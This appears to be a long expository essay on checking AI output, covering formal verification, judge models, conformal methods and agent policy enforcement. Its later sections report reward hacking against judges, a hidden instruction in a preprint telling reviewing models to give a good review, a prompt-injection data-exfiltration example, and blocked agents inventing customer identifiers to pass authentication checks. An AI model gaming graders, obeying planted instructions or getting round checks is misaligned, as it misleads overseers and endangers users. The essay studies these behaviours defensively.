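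On Lean, claimcheck accepted 87.4% of the faithful statements and rejected 88.4% of the unfaithful ones. Suppose a model writes 1,000 Lean statements and 100 of them are unfaithful. Claimcheck would accept about 787 of the 900 faithful statements, reject the other 113, and accept about 12 of the unfaithful ones. About 1.5% of the accepted statements would then be unfaithful. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of the original statements are unfaithful. If 40% were, about 8% of the accepted statements would be unfaithful.

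The simpler method with the list is better at rejecting unfaithful Lean statements. It rejected 95.9% of them, but accepted only about 70.5% of the faithful ones. Of the same 1,000 statements, it would accept about 639, of which about four (0.6%) would be unfaithful. It is therefore the better choice on Lean for someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong approvals, even though its average score is lower.

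Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. In Isabelle, 92% of the unfaithful statements simply mean the opposite of the original. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier test, Mathesis, in which direct comparison beat back-translation on Lean statements that models had actually written. Back-translation also helps less when the judge is stronger. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4 and 94.8 when it compared both texts directly, and adding back-translation to the list changed its scores by less than a point.

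### Checking against a grammar

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks a language model's formula without asking a language model for the verdict. It uses the English Resource Grammar, a large set of hand-written rules, to work out the possible readings of a sentence and turn them into formulas. A solver then tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. FOL-Proof accepts the formula if it matches a reading, rejects it if a complete search finds no match among the readings the system can handle, and otherwise leaves it undecided.

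For "Every guard watched a door", it can accept both the separate-doors formula and the single-door formula. This is better than comparing a translation with one reference answer, since Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of the sentences in such collections had more than one legitimate reading. But a company that meant a single door could still get the separate-doors formula.

The test sentences were much simpler than a company policy. A typical one is "If someone is luminous and they admire the otter then they are not placid." Clark and Katz first gave FOL-Proof correct translations from four test sets. It accepted all of them in three sets, but in the fourth, ProofWriter, it accepted 77.8% and left 22.2% undecided. They then tried translations by three small language models, and FOL-Proof agreed with the reference verdict at least 99.7% of the time. (For ProofWriter, this test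 included only sentences from the part of English that the system supports.)

On LongFaithCheck, a set of longer sentences that Clark and Katz wrote to be difficult, only 692 of the 3,000 translations were right according to the reference. FOL-Proof accepted those and ten others, so 1.4% of its approvals were wrong by that standard. Five of the ten involved sentences like "Some guard watches every door", which can also mean that every door has a guard, though perhaps not the same one. The other five involved sentences like "Some guard is not armed", which a model translated as "No guard is armed" and FOL-Proof accepted. If two of a museum's three guards are armed, the first sentence is true and the second is false. The grammar permits that reading, but people hardly ever mean it.

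Clark and Katz also gave a solver only the logic problems in which FOL-Proof had accepted the translation of every sentence. Every answer was correct, but the solver answered only 25.5% of the problems in ProofWriter, 56.7% in PrOntoQA and 70.2% in RuleTaker. Longer texts are less likely to pass. If FOL-Proof had a 95% chance of accepting each sentence's translation, independently of the others, it would accept every translation in a 20-sentence policy only 36% of the time.

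FOL-Proof can't yet handle the park's policy, because it doesn't cover words like "can" and "must" when they express permission or duty, and its logic has no arithmetic. It also needs a set of conventions for each kind of text. In RuleTaker, for instance, "the cat" names one animal, while in PrOntoQA "cat" is a class. Clark and Katz wrote these conventions with a language model's help and then kept them unchanged, so the verdicts are repeatable, but the conventions could be wrong.

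### Specifications for programs

A model that writes a specification for existing code can also go wrong by describing what the code does instead of what the user wanted. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 500 correct and 903 incorrect. Three language models received each program with its requirement and wrote a specification in ACSL, a formal language for C. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

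One contest problem defines a series of rhombuses made of square cells. The first is a single cell, and each later one adds every cell that shares a side with the previous one, so the sizes are 1, 5, 13 and so on. A correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1 for the nth rhombus. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted the program at once. Given the requirement as well, it wrote a specification that followed the step-by-step definition, and the proof failed because the verifier couldn't show that the definition and the formula give the same result.

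The more faithful specification failed here, while the copied one would have passed even if the code had been wrong. If the programmer had typed 2n(n + 1) + 1, a specification with the same formula would still have matched the code, even though that formula gives five cells for the first rhombus.

Wang and colleagues found that each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. Most of the other specifications were invalid ACSL, failed verification for the wrong reason or were too complicated to classify. A smaller number let a wrong program pass. With GPT-5.5's specifications, the verifier passed 126 of the 500 right programs and 33 of the 903 wrong ones, so about a fifth of the programs that passed were wrong. With GPT-5.4-mini's, it passed 73 right programs and 83 wrong ones.

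These shares look worse than they would in ordinary use, because the test set contained nearly two wrong programs for every right one. With equal numbers of right and wrong programs, about 13% of those that passed with GPT-5.5's specifications would be wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, which has a language model reason about the program in ordinary English without proving anything. On a smaller sample, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the right programs and 6.4% of the wrong ones. With equal numbers, about 7% of the programs it accepted would be wrong. For these programs, an informal judgment was more reliable than a valid proof based on an unreliable specification. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, and switching them on might narrow the gap.

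People make such mistakes too. Amster and colleagues report that the creators of another benchmark, for programs with machine-checked proofs, reviewed its specifications and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were badly translated. CLEVER's human-written specifications also had apparent errors. Researchers who use such benchmarks to measure how well AI systems write verified programs are therefore measuring partly against flawed specifications.

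### Mathematics

Translation should be easier in mathematics, because the vocabulary already has formal definitions. A model that translates a sentence about prime numbers can use Lean's definition of a prime, which thousands of theorems rely on. In the park example, the model had to create a term like `isEntryAllowed` and select the rules that apply to it.

Mathematical statements have traps of their own, though. Take the claim that subtracting one whole number from another never gives a negative result. It is false, since 3 − 5 is −2. But Lean accepts this proof:

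`theorem never_negative (a b : ℕ) : 0 ≤ a - b := Nat.zero_le _`

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtraction in Lean has to return a number of the same type, so 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers. With that definition, the theorem is true and the proof is valid. Replacing ℕ with ℤ, the symbol for the integers, gives the statement the English sentence expresses, and that statement has no proof. A model that often fails to prove statements about integers might learn to write ℕ instead, because the proofs then succeed.

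Some problems don't have a single obvious translation. A competition problem may ask for the largest number with some property, but a theorem has to state something true or false. PutnamBench, the source of claimcheck's mathematical statements, therefore stores the answer separately from the theorem. If a translation includes the answer, the AI only has to prove that it is right, which may be much easier than finding it. If the answer is left out, the AI might supply a description that repeats the question, such as "the largest number with this property".

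Even good translations of the same problem can look different. PutnamBench contains the same problems in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, and its contributors wrote the versions independently. Amster and colleagues found that for 63% of the problems shared by Lean and Isabelle, the two versions contain different numbers of numerals. A reviewer has to understand both the problem and the formula, because matching symbols to words isn't enough.

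### Why no proof can settle faithfulness

Suppose the park's manager wants a proof that the tax rule is faithful to "A federal tax of 10% applies to the final expense." A proof assistant works only with formal statements, so someone has to express the sentence's meaning as a formula. The proof assistant can then show that the tax rule is equivalent to that formula. But the manager still needs to know whether the formula is faithful to the sentence, and proving that would require another formula.

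Every method must rely at some point on an unproved translation. CLEVER relies on a specification written by a person, and FOL-Proof relies on its grammar and conventions. Clark and Katz acknowledge that their guarantee assumes every reading their system derives is an acceptable reading of the sentence.

One reply is that nobody needs a proof that the translation is correct. Tests, equivalent restatements and careful reading can make a mistake so unlikely that it hardly matters, and people accept that level of risk in most other things they rely on. This seems right in principle, and the regress argument does not refute it. The size of the remaining risk depends on the method and the text.

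Tests work well when they include cases where different readings of a rule give different results. The manager may not be able to read the tax rule, but can say whether a senior with $35.40 should get in by buying 15 credits. That answer settles what "final expense" means, because the manager has the authority to decide. Ordinary test cases, such as a visitor who uses no credits, wouldn't reveal the ambiguity. The fee and the expense are the same amount for that visitor, so both versions of the rule give the same tax and would pass any number of such tests.

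A solver can help find the right case. When Amazon's language models disagree about a translation, the service shows the user two versions and a situation in which one is true and the other is false. This is probably the best use of formal tools in the process, because it turns a disagreement between formulas into a question the manager can answer. But it only works if at least one model produces the other reading.

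An equivalent restatement is strong evidence that a formal statement is faithful when people can understand the restatement independently, as with Lagarias's version of the Riemann Hypothesis. Automatic restatements are weaker evidence. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a legal rule into logic, translate the formula back into English, and then translate that English into logic again. If a solver finds the two formulas equivalent, they count this as evidence that the first is faithful to the rule. They tried the method on the Texas Transportation Code and the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code.

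But suppose the first translation leaves out the park's credits and the later translations are perfect. The English version and the second formula will also leave out the credits, so the two formulas will agree even though both are wrong. Clark and Katz's results suggest this is a serious problem in practice. When they ran a similar test on ProofWriter with a small language model, the test accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22.0% of those with a planted error. Claimcheck avoids this weakness because it compares the back-translation with the original text.

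Human review is most convincing when a statement is short and many people have reason to examine it. For example, reviewers could compare Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis with definitions that other theorems already used. CLEVER's specifications were also short, but evidently nobody had read them as carefully. For company policies, An and colleagues say that reviewing every rule gives strong assurance but becomes difficult when there are many complicated rules that affect one another. Their service can use fixed templates, rather than a language model, to display the rules in structured English so that reviewers don't have to read the logic.

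The reply therefore works best for statements that people write once and use many times. If a park spends a week reviewing its fee rules, it can use them for every visitor that year. But the service must also translate each new question and answer, and nobody can review a million of those translations by hand. Even if a manager approved a perfect set of rules, the service could tell a visitor the wrong thing because a model misread "I'm bringing my mother, who is 70" as a statement about the visitor's own age.

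## Checking text that is not translated

A company that can't review a million translations can leave the chatbot's answers in English and check them. Another language model usually does this, and how reliable its approval is depends on what it had to decide.

### One claim at a time

Suppose a chatbot writes this paragraph:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and moved to Paris in 1891. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband, Pierre, and won another in 1911. She was never elected to the French Academy of Sciences.

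A claim-by-claim checker takes it through three steps:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into claims that make sense on their own, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw."
2. A search program looks for passages about each claim, on the web or in a fixed set of documents.
3. A language model decides whether the passages support the claim. This is natural language inference, with a passage as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

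The whole paragraph is true, but the checker can go wrong at every step. When it splits the text into claims, it may turn "won another in 1911" into "Marie Curie won another Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911", which is false because her second prize was in chemistry. When it searches for "Curie" and "Academy", it may find a passage about Curie's election in 1905 that refers to Pierre, and would then reject a true claim about Marie. In the last step, the passage may state only that she left Poland for France in late 1891. A lenient model would accept the claim about Paris, while a strict one would reject it because the passage doesn't name the city.

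False claims can also pass, for instance if a poorly checked website repeats them. An approval therefore shows only that a language model classified some source as supporting the claim.

In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAFE, a checker of this kind, on about 16,000 claims that paid annotators had labelled. SAFE agreed with the annotators on 72% of them. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76, so the annotators' labels were a poor standard too.

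Some claims can be checked without such judgment. A program can look up whether a cited paper exists, which is worth doing. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports an audit that found that about one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The third step is still needed to check whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it.

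Even a perfect claim checker can approve a misleading text. An example is "Marie Curie worked with radium for more than thirty years. She lived to 66, longer than the average person born in France in 1867." Both sentences are true, but a reader could easily conclude that radium is harmless. Curie died of aplastic anaemia, probably because of her exposure to radiation. The checker would not detect this omission, because it only compares the claims in the text with sources.

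### Small errors in long texts

If a report makes 50 claims and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For that chance to reach 90%, each claim would need about a 99.8% chance of being right.

Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that confuses two people will get several facts wrong at once. If the 50 claims formed ten groups of five that were right or wrong together, about 82% of reports would contain no errors, though the average would still be one wrong claim per report.

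If the errors are again independent and a checker catches nine wrong claims in ten, the share of reports without errors rises from 36% to about 90%. If the checker also rejects 5% of the true claims, each report loses two or three correct statements. That seems a good trade for a medical leaflet, as long as none of the lost statements is a warning.

### Judge models and rubrics

A judge model is a language model that grades text. People can ask it about qualities that can't be checked against a list of sources, such as whether a summary is fair, and it always produces an answer. The answer is a prediction of what a competent reader would think.

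In an early test, published in 2023 by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 and human judges chose the better of two chatbot answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, while the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. But when both answers came from the same chatbot and the researchers swapped their order, GPT-4 kept its choice in only 65% of cases. The researchers also padded some answers by repeating a list in different words. Two weaker models preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Later work found that models used as judges tend to favour their own text. Today's models are probably better on all of these, but a judge can agree with people most of the time and still have faults that a writer could exploit.

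Some writers already try to influence the language models that review their work. Retraction Watch reports that Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found an instruction hidden in a figure in a preprint. It was written in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph, and it directed any language model reading the paper to give it "a balanced but ultimately good review". This method wouldn't work on a proof checker, which can have bugs but doesn't follow instructions written in the proof.

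A rubric narrows the judge's task from grading an answer as a whole to awarding points for each criterion on a list. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians helped write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on whether an answer met a criterion about as well as physicians agreed with one another. There is much more room for dispute over whether an answer "explains the risks clearly" than over whether it "tells the user to call an ambulance." A rubric also covers only what its writers thought of, so an answer can earn every point and still contain a dangerous sentence.

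Written policies are a harder test, because they differ from one company to the next. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge, also called AdaGuard, that reads a message and a list of policies and decides whether the message violates each one. The paper tests AdaGuard and several other judges on policies from 20 categories excluded from AdaGuard's training. Google's Gemma-4-26b had the best F1 score, 88.8%, and AdaGuard scored 88.2%. F1 combines the share of real violations that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are real. If both shares were 88.8%, the judge would miss about one violation in nine, and about one in nine of its alarms would be false.

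On HarmBench, an older test with a fixed idea of harm, several of the same judges scored 100%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help with the new policies. The judge SafeGuard-20b fell from 86.7% to 77.7% when it reasoned longer, and took almost eight times as long. The comparison leaves out the strongest models of 2026. Language models generated the reference verdicts and people then validated them, so a score of 88.8% measures agreement with those verdicts, some of which may be wrong.

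### Removing claims until an error is unlikely

Unlike these checks, conformal methods come with a limit on how often they fail. The method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) deletes claims from an answer until the chance that any wrong claim remains is below a chosen level.

Each claim first needs a confidence score from 0 to 1. One way to get it is to put the same question to the model many times and count how often the claim comes back. The system then deletes every claim that scores at or below some threshold, which it chooses as follows:

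1. Collect some questions like the ones users will ask, let the model answer them, and have people mark every claim right or wrong.
2. For each answer, write down the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim, or 0 if it has none. This is the answer's cutoff, because deleting everything at or below it removes all the errors.
3. Put the cutoffs in order. With nine questions, they might be 0.05, 0.12, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71 and 0.88.
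4. For an 80% guarantee, use the eighth, 0.71, as the threshold for every future answer.

A user then asks a tenth question. Nobody has checked the claims in the new answer, so its cutoff is unknown. But if all ten questions come from the same source in random order, the new cutoff is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, ignoring ties. In eight of those places it is no higher than 0.71, so deleting every claim that scores 0.71 or lower removes all the wrong ones. The shortened answer therefore has an 80% chance of containing no errors.

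With n questions and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the cutoff at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) puts the resulting probability of an error-free answer between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Nine questions are too few for a 95% guarantee, because the formula gives position 10 and there are only nine cutoffs. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 questions.

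The derivation holds however good or bad the confidence scores are. If they are useless, the system can still meet its target by deleting nearly everything, since an empty answer contains no false claims. The guarantee also applies to the whole answer, so there is no need to multiply probabilities across claims, as there was for the 50-claim report. Instead, the system deletes more of a long text to meet the target.

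But the 80% is an average over questions like those in the calibration set. Suppose a medical chatbot has a 90% guarantee, and four in five of its questions are about common illnesses while the rest are about rare diseases. It could answer 99% of the first group without errors but only 54% of the second and still average 90%, because 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 54% = 90%, so a patient with a rare disease who relied on the 90% would be badly misled. If users start asking about something new, such as a drug that came out last month, even the average may no longer hold. The guarantee also doesn't show whether the particular answer on a patient's screen contains an error.

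Researchers have tried to improve on guarantees that hold only on average. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) lets the threshold depend on the prompt, so a system could be stricter with hard questions. However, the system returns a set of candidate answers and guarantees only that at least one of them is right, with the chosen probability. A set of one right answer and four wrong ones meets this guarantee, but it is useful only if somebody can tell which answer is right.

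Deleting claims can also damage an argument. If a system removes the second step of a calculation, the third may still be true, but the reader can no longer see why. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* therefore aims to keep a set of claims that is coherent as well as factual. None of these methods detects a misleading omission, and deletion can create one. If the original text had mentioned Curie's cause of death but that claim had received a low confidence score, the system would have removed information the reader needed.

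### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematical proofs written in prose ought to be the easiest long texts to check. Their terms have exact definitions, each step should follow from earlier ones, and experts usually agree on whether it does.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model, on 372 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI described the collection as raw research data and acknowledged that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors. It was more confident in August, when it released ten results with Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

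OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. A kernel catches this kind of mistake, which a tired reader can miss. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

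Three withdrawals out of 722 is a tiny share, but it includes only problems people had found after one day. Andrew Sutherland, who also checked the Riemann proof, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the part without Lean proofs.

He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the model was given roughly 4,000 problems, so it had more than 3,600 chances to produce a convincing proof that didn't work. If the selection process had let through 2% of those failures, more than 70 of the 372 published results would be wrong. Nothing suggests that the true figure is that high, but outsiders can't estimate it without seeing the failures, though they don't need to for the results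 with Lean proofs.

The obvious alternative is to read the manuscripts, but this has gone badly in some cases. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Melissa Lee of Monash University says in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a colleague could make no sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. When she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, it replied that this was "a serious hallucination". A judge's verdict settles little without a specific error that someone can look up, so this reply doesn't show that the result is wrong.

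### What a Lean proof does for the prose beside it

A Lean proof of the main theorem doesn't certify the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1, and this is the "proof":

`p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0, since both factors are nonnegative`

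The factorization is wrong. At x = 0, p is 1, but the right-hand side is −1. The remark about the factors is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean confirms that the theorem is true, but the errors remain in the prose argument.

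The mismatches Bastounis and colleagues found in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper are milder. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. This does not affect the final Lean result, but Lean has not confirmed the lemma as printed. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's version is false, and conclude that it needs the same peer review as any other proof. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

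### Who can grade a prose proof

Competition problems are easy to grade because each has a known solution and a marking scheme. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that in July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and that three former medallists independently graded its prose proofs. Research problems have no marking scheme. OpenAI released its attempts at ten of them in February 2026 and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

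Language models were poor graders until recently. In March 2025 Ivo Petrov and colleagues had experts grade several models' solutions to that year's US olympiad, then had two language models grade the same solutions. The automatic graders awarded up to 20 times as many points as the experts, often for unjustified steps.

By November 2025, a team at Google DeepMind under Thang Luong had a much better grader, which received a reference solution and marking guidelines along with each proof. Across a range of AI systems, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. But these figures compare each system's overall score, in which mistakes on single proofs can cancel out, so such a grader can rank AI systems well and still be wrong about the one proof that a mathematician wants to use. Most of the October problems also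 had no reference solution to give it.

### Programs and English specifications

Programs allow a cleaner comparison between judges and checkers, because researchers can know which programs have bugs. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, built NLForge, which imitates formal verification of C programs but uses specifications written in English. It starts with the functions that call no others. For each one, a language model specifies what callers must ensure, such as "p must not have been previously freed", and what the function does when those conditions are met. When NLForge reaches a function that calls these, the model checks the calls against the specifications instead of rereading all the code. The specifications are structured like Hoare triples, but the method relies on a language model's judgment instead of proof.

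Li and Song tested it on 2,786 cases from a software verification competition. Each asks whether a program is free of a certain kind of fault, such as writing outside its memory. CPAchecker is a conventional verifier that works with logic:

| Checker | Bugs found | Bugs missed | Safe cases approved | False alarms | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLForge with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,262 | 4 | 1,166 | 354 | 0 |
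| NLForge with GPT-5.4 | 1,101 | 165 | 1,290 | 230 | 0 |
| CPAchecker | 1,174 | 0 | 1,365 | 0 | 247 |

With Sonnet, NLForge found more bugs than CPAchecker, and only four of its 1,170 approvals were wrong, which is impressive for a method that produces no proofs. With GPT-5.4, 165 of 1,455 approvals were wrong, or about one in nine, and a user who saw only the verdicts couldn't have told the two models apart. CPAchecker approved more safe cases than NLForge with Sonnet and made no mistakes. The competition's scoring rule deducts 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a missed bug. Under that rule, NLForge with Sonnet would score −2,198 points and CPAchecker 3,904.

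With the English notes, NLForge missed 216 bugs across three models, compared with 301 when the model read the whole program at once. But false alarms rose from 863 to 948, so the total number of errors did not change. Li and Song recommend using the method to find bugs and decide which to look at first, but caution against treating its verdicts as proof.

This test was also favourable because "never writes outside its memory" has an exact meaning, so anyone could count the errors. And because the model derives its notes from the code, the notes can't show that the program does something other than what its user wanted.

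### Training on checkers and on judges

Developers use the same checks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, including any wrong ones the program accepts.

When a sound checker scores a model's output, the reward is wrong only where the specification is wrong. A model can still learn to write ℕ where the problem needs ℤ, or to return an empty list from a sorting routine with a weak postcondition. But a developer can find the fault in the specification and correct it once. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, as arguing after the Riemann proof that the same methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test".

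A judge can also reward text that only looks right. In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues were training a model, using a language model to judge its answers, when the answers shrank to openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", with no solution after them. The judge had been accepting these as correct. The researchers then found that several well-known models, including GPT-4o, sometimes accepted such an opening, or even a single colon, as a correct answer. Judges trained on examples of these empty answers mostly stopped accepting them, though a model under training may find another way to fool the judge.

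DeepSeek guarded against this with its R1 model in 2025. It used fixed rules to score mathematics and code. It added learned judges of helpfulness only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them led the model to exploit them. AdaGuard combines both kinds of reward. It earns points for verdicts that match the reference labels, and a judge's score for the quality of its reasoning scales those points.

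Prose proofs are hard to grade in large numbers without using a model as the judge. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked in June 2025 that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those". In November DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs as experts had, and a second to check that the flaws the first reported were real. DeepSeek then used the grader to train a proof writer, which scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition, by DeepSeek's own assessment. Training on a judge's grades can therefore work very well, at least where experts agree on the grades and the judge's reasons are checked.

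It is less clear whether improving a model on checkable tasks also makes it a better writer. DeepSeek trained an earlier version, R1-Zero, almost entirely on tasks with checkable answers. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a model on the same mathematics problems. The copy that learned by reinforcement also improved at other subjects and at following instructions, while the copy that imitated worked solutions often got worse at them. The other tasks mostly had checkable answers too, so the result is weak evidence about whether such training improves essay writing.

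Rubrics may help with open-ended answers. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on rubric scores gave better medical answers than models trained on a single overall grade. But a judge with a rubric also did the final scoring, so part of the gain may come from the models learning to satisfy rubrics. The most striking evidence from 2026, though anecdotal, is OpenAI's October manuscripts. The model that wrote them is among the strongest ever built at mathematics, but some of the papers are so badly written that experts in the field gave up on them.

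## Proving limits on what an AI system does

One proposal is to prove something about an AI system's actions and leave its text unverified. It applies mainly to agents, which are language models that use tools to read files, send messages or spend money. A company can't prove that an email from its agent is accurate or wise, but it can record where the email is going and which files the agent read before writing it.

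### One email and a formal policy

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarize a supplier's document and email her the summary. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the document to send internal data to an outside address. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, and it works because language models sometimes obey such instructions. The agent opens a confidential file and tries to email its contents to the attacker.

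Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a program that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. It records each message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced it. The company writes its policy in Datalog, a logical language originally designed for searching databases:

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
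Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". When the agent tries to send the email, FORGE holds it and applies the rules:

1. The supplier's document is untrusted, so it is tainted. The email depends on the document, so the email is tainted too.
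2. The confidential file is sensitive, and the email depends on it, so the email has a secret.
3. The email is also going outside the company, so all three conditions for `Deny` are true. FORGE blocks the email and tells the agent why.

FORGE doesn't need the agent's reason for trying to send the email. Datalog is also simple enough that evaluating a policy always ends with one definite answer, whereas a search for a proof in first-order logic may run forever. In one test, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

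FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never happens, provided that every relevant action passes through FORGE and the recorded facts are right. If the agent can open a network connection that FORGE doesn't monitor, the guarantee doesn't cover anything the agent sends over it.

This policy also blocks harmless emails, because FORGE treats everything in the model's conversation history as a possible influence on its next message. If the employee then asks the agent to send the supplier a thank-you note, the policy blocks the note even if it contains nothing secret.

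The policy allows the summary regardless of what it says, because it stays inside the company. If the summary says the supplier's contract runs for two years when it actually runs for three, no rule in the policy covers the error.

Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy is correct, but their own work shows how hard it is to write a correct one. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the largest file in a folder. A natural rule lets the agent delete a file if a listing of the folder shows it as the largest. But once the agent has deleted a 9 GB file, a new listing may show a 5 GB file as the largest, and the rule would let the agent delete that too. To prevent this, they added a second rule that blocks the deletion if any listing in the conversation shows a different file as the largest. Their policy also had no rule about hotel prices, and in three test runs an attacker got the agent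 to book the most expensive hotel in Paris.

### What blocking costs

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. The agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Every setting in this table also repeats the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
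| Repeating the request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A language model chooses which tools to allow | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with a strict policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with a finer policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The strict policy forbids any consequential action once the agent has read something untrusted. The finer policy checks each action separately, for example by checking whether the recipient's address came from the user. It is much more useful, but the agent still completes about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks than it does without FORGE. Some of the remaining attacks counted as successful were attempts that FORGE had blocked. Excluding them, the attack success rate falls to 0.3% under the strict policy and 0.2% under the finer one.

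Blocking an agent's actions can also help it do its job. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the average success rate of three stronger models from 74.7% to 81.5%. The agents could read why FORGE had blocked an action and try something else.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, one of which had a far worse result. A monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, the agents made up customer identifiers to get past the authentication checks. That study used two small open models and nobody has replicated its figures, so the airline results are probably a better guide to what a capable agent does. Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, including this one.

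They conclude that the main bottleneck is translating requirements into formal specifications. When GPT-4o wrote planning problems in a formal language for one benchmark, 96.1% were well-formed but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. Newer models would probably do better, but Palumbo and colleagues saw the same problem in 2026, when one of their five automatic translations of the airline's rules blocked a legitimate cancellation in every trial.

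### Checking a model while it reasons

FORGE waits until the agent tries to act. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, also check the reasoning that comes before. Take a model that is looking for a path through a maze. It mixes moves with remarks and abandoned ideas, so an ordinary program can't easily pick out the moves. Their system, interwhen, proceeds like this:

1. At intervals, it makes a copy of the model's run and asks the copy to list the moves so far. The original keeps working in the meantime.
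2. Ordinary code checks whether those moves are legal.
3. If one goes through a wall, interwhen discards everything the original has written since the copy was made, adds a note about the mistake and lets the model continue.
4. If five corrections fail, interwhen reports that it has no solution.

Code has to check a tool call that changes something before the call runs. For example, if a shop refunds cancelled orders only to the original payment method, the code compares the refund's destination with that method before any money moves.

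Any answer that interwhen returns has passed all the checks, provided the copy described the reasoning correctly. That description is a model's prediction, so it can be wrong, but it was wrong for only 0.04% of the maze states.

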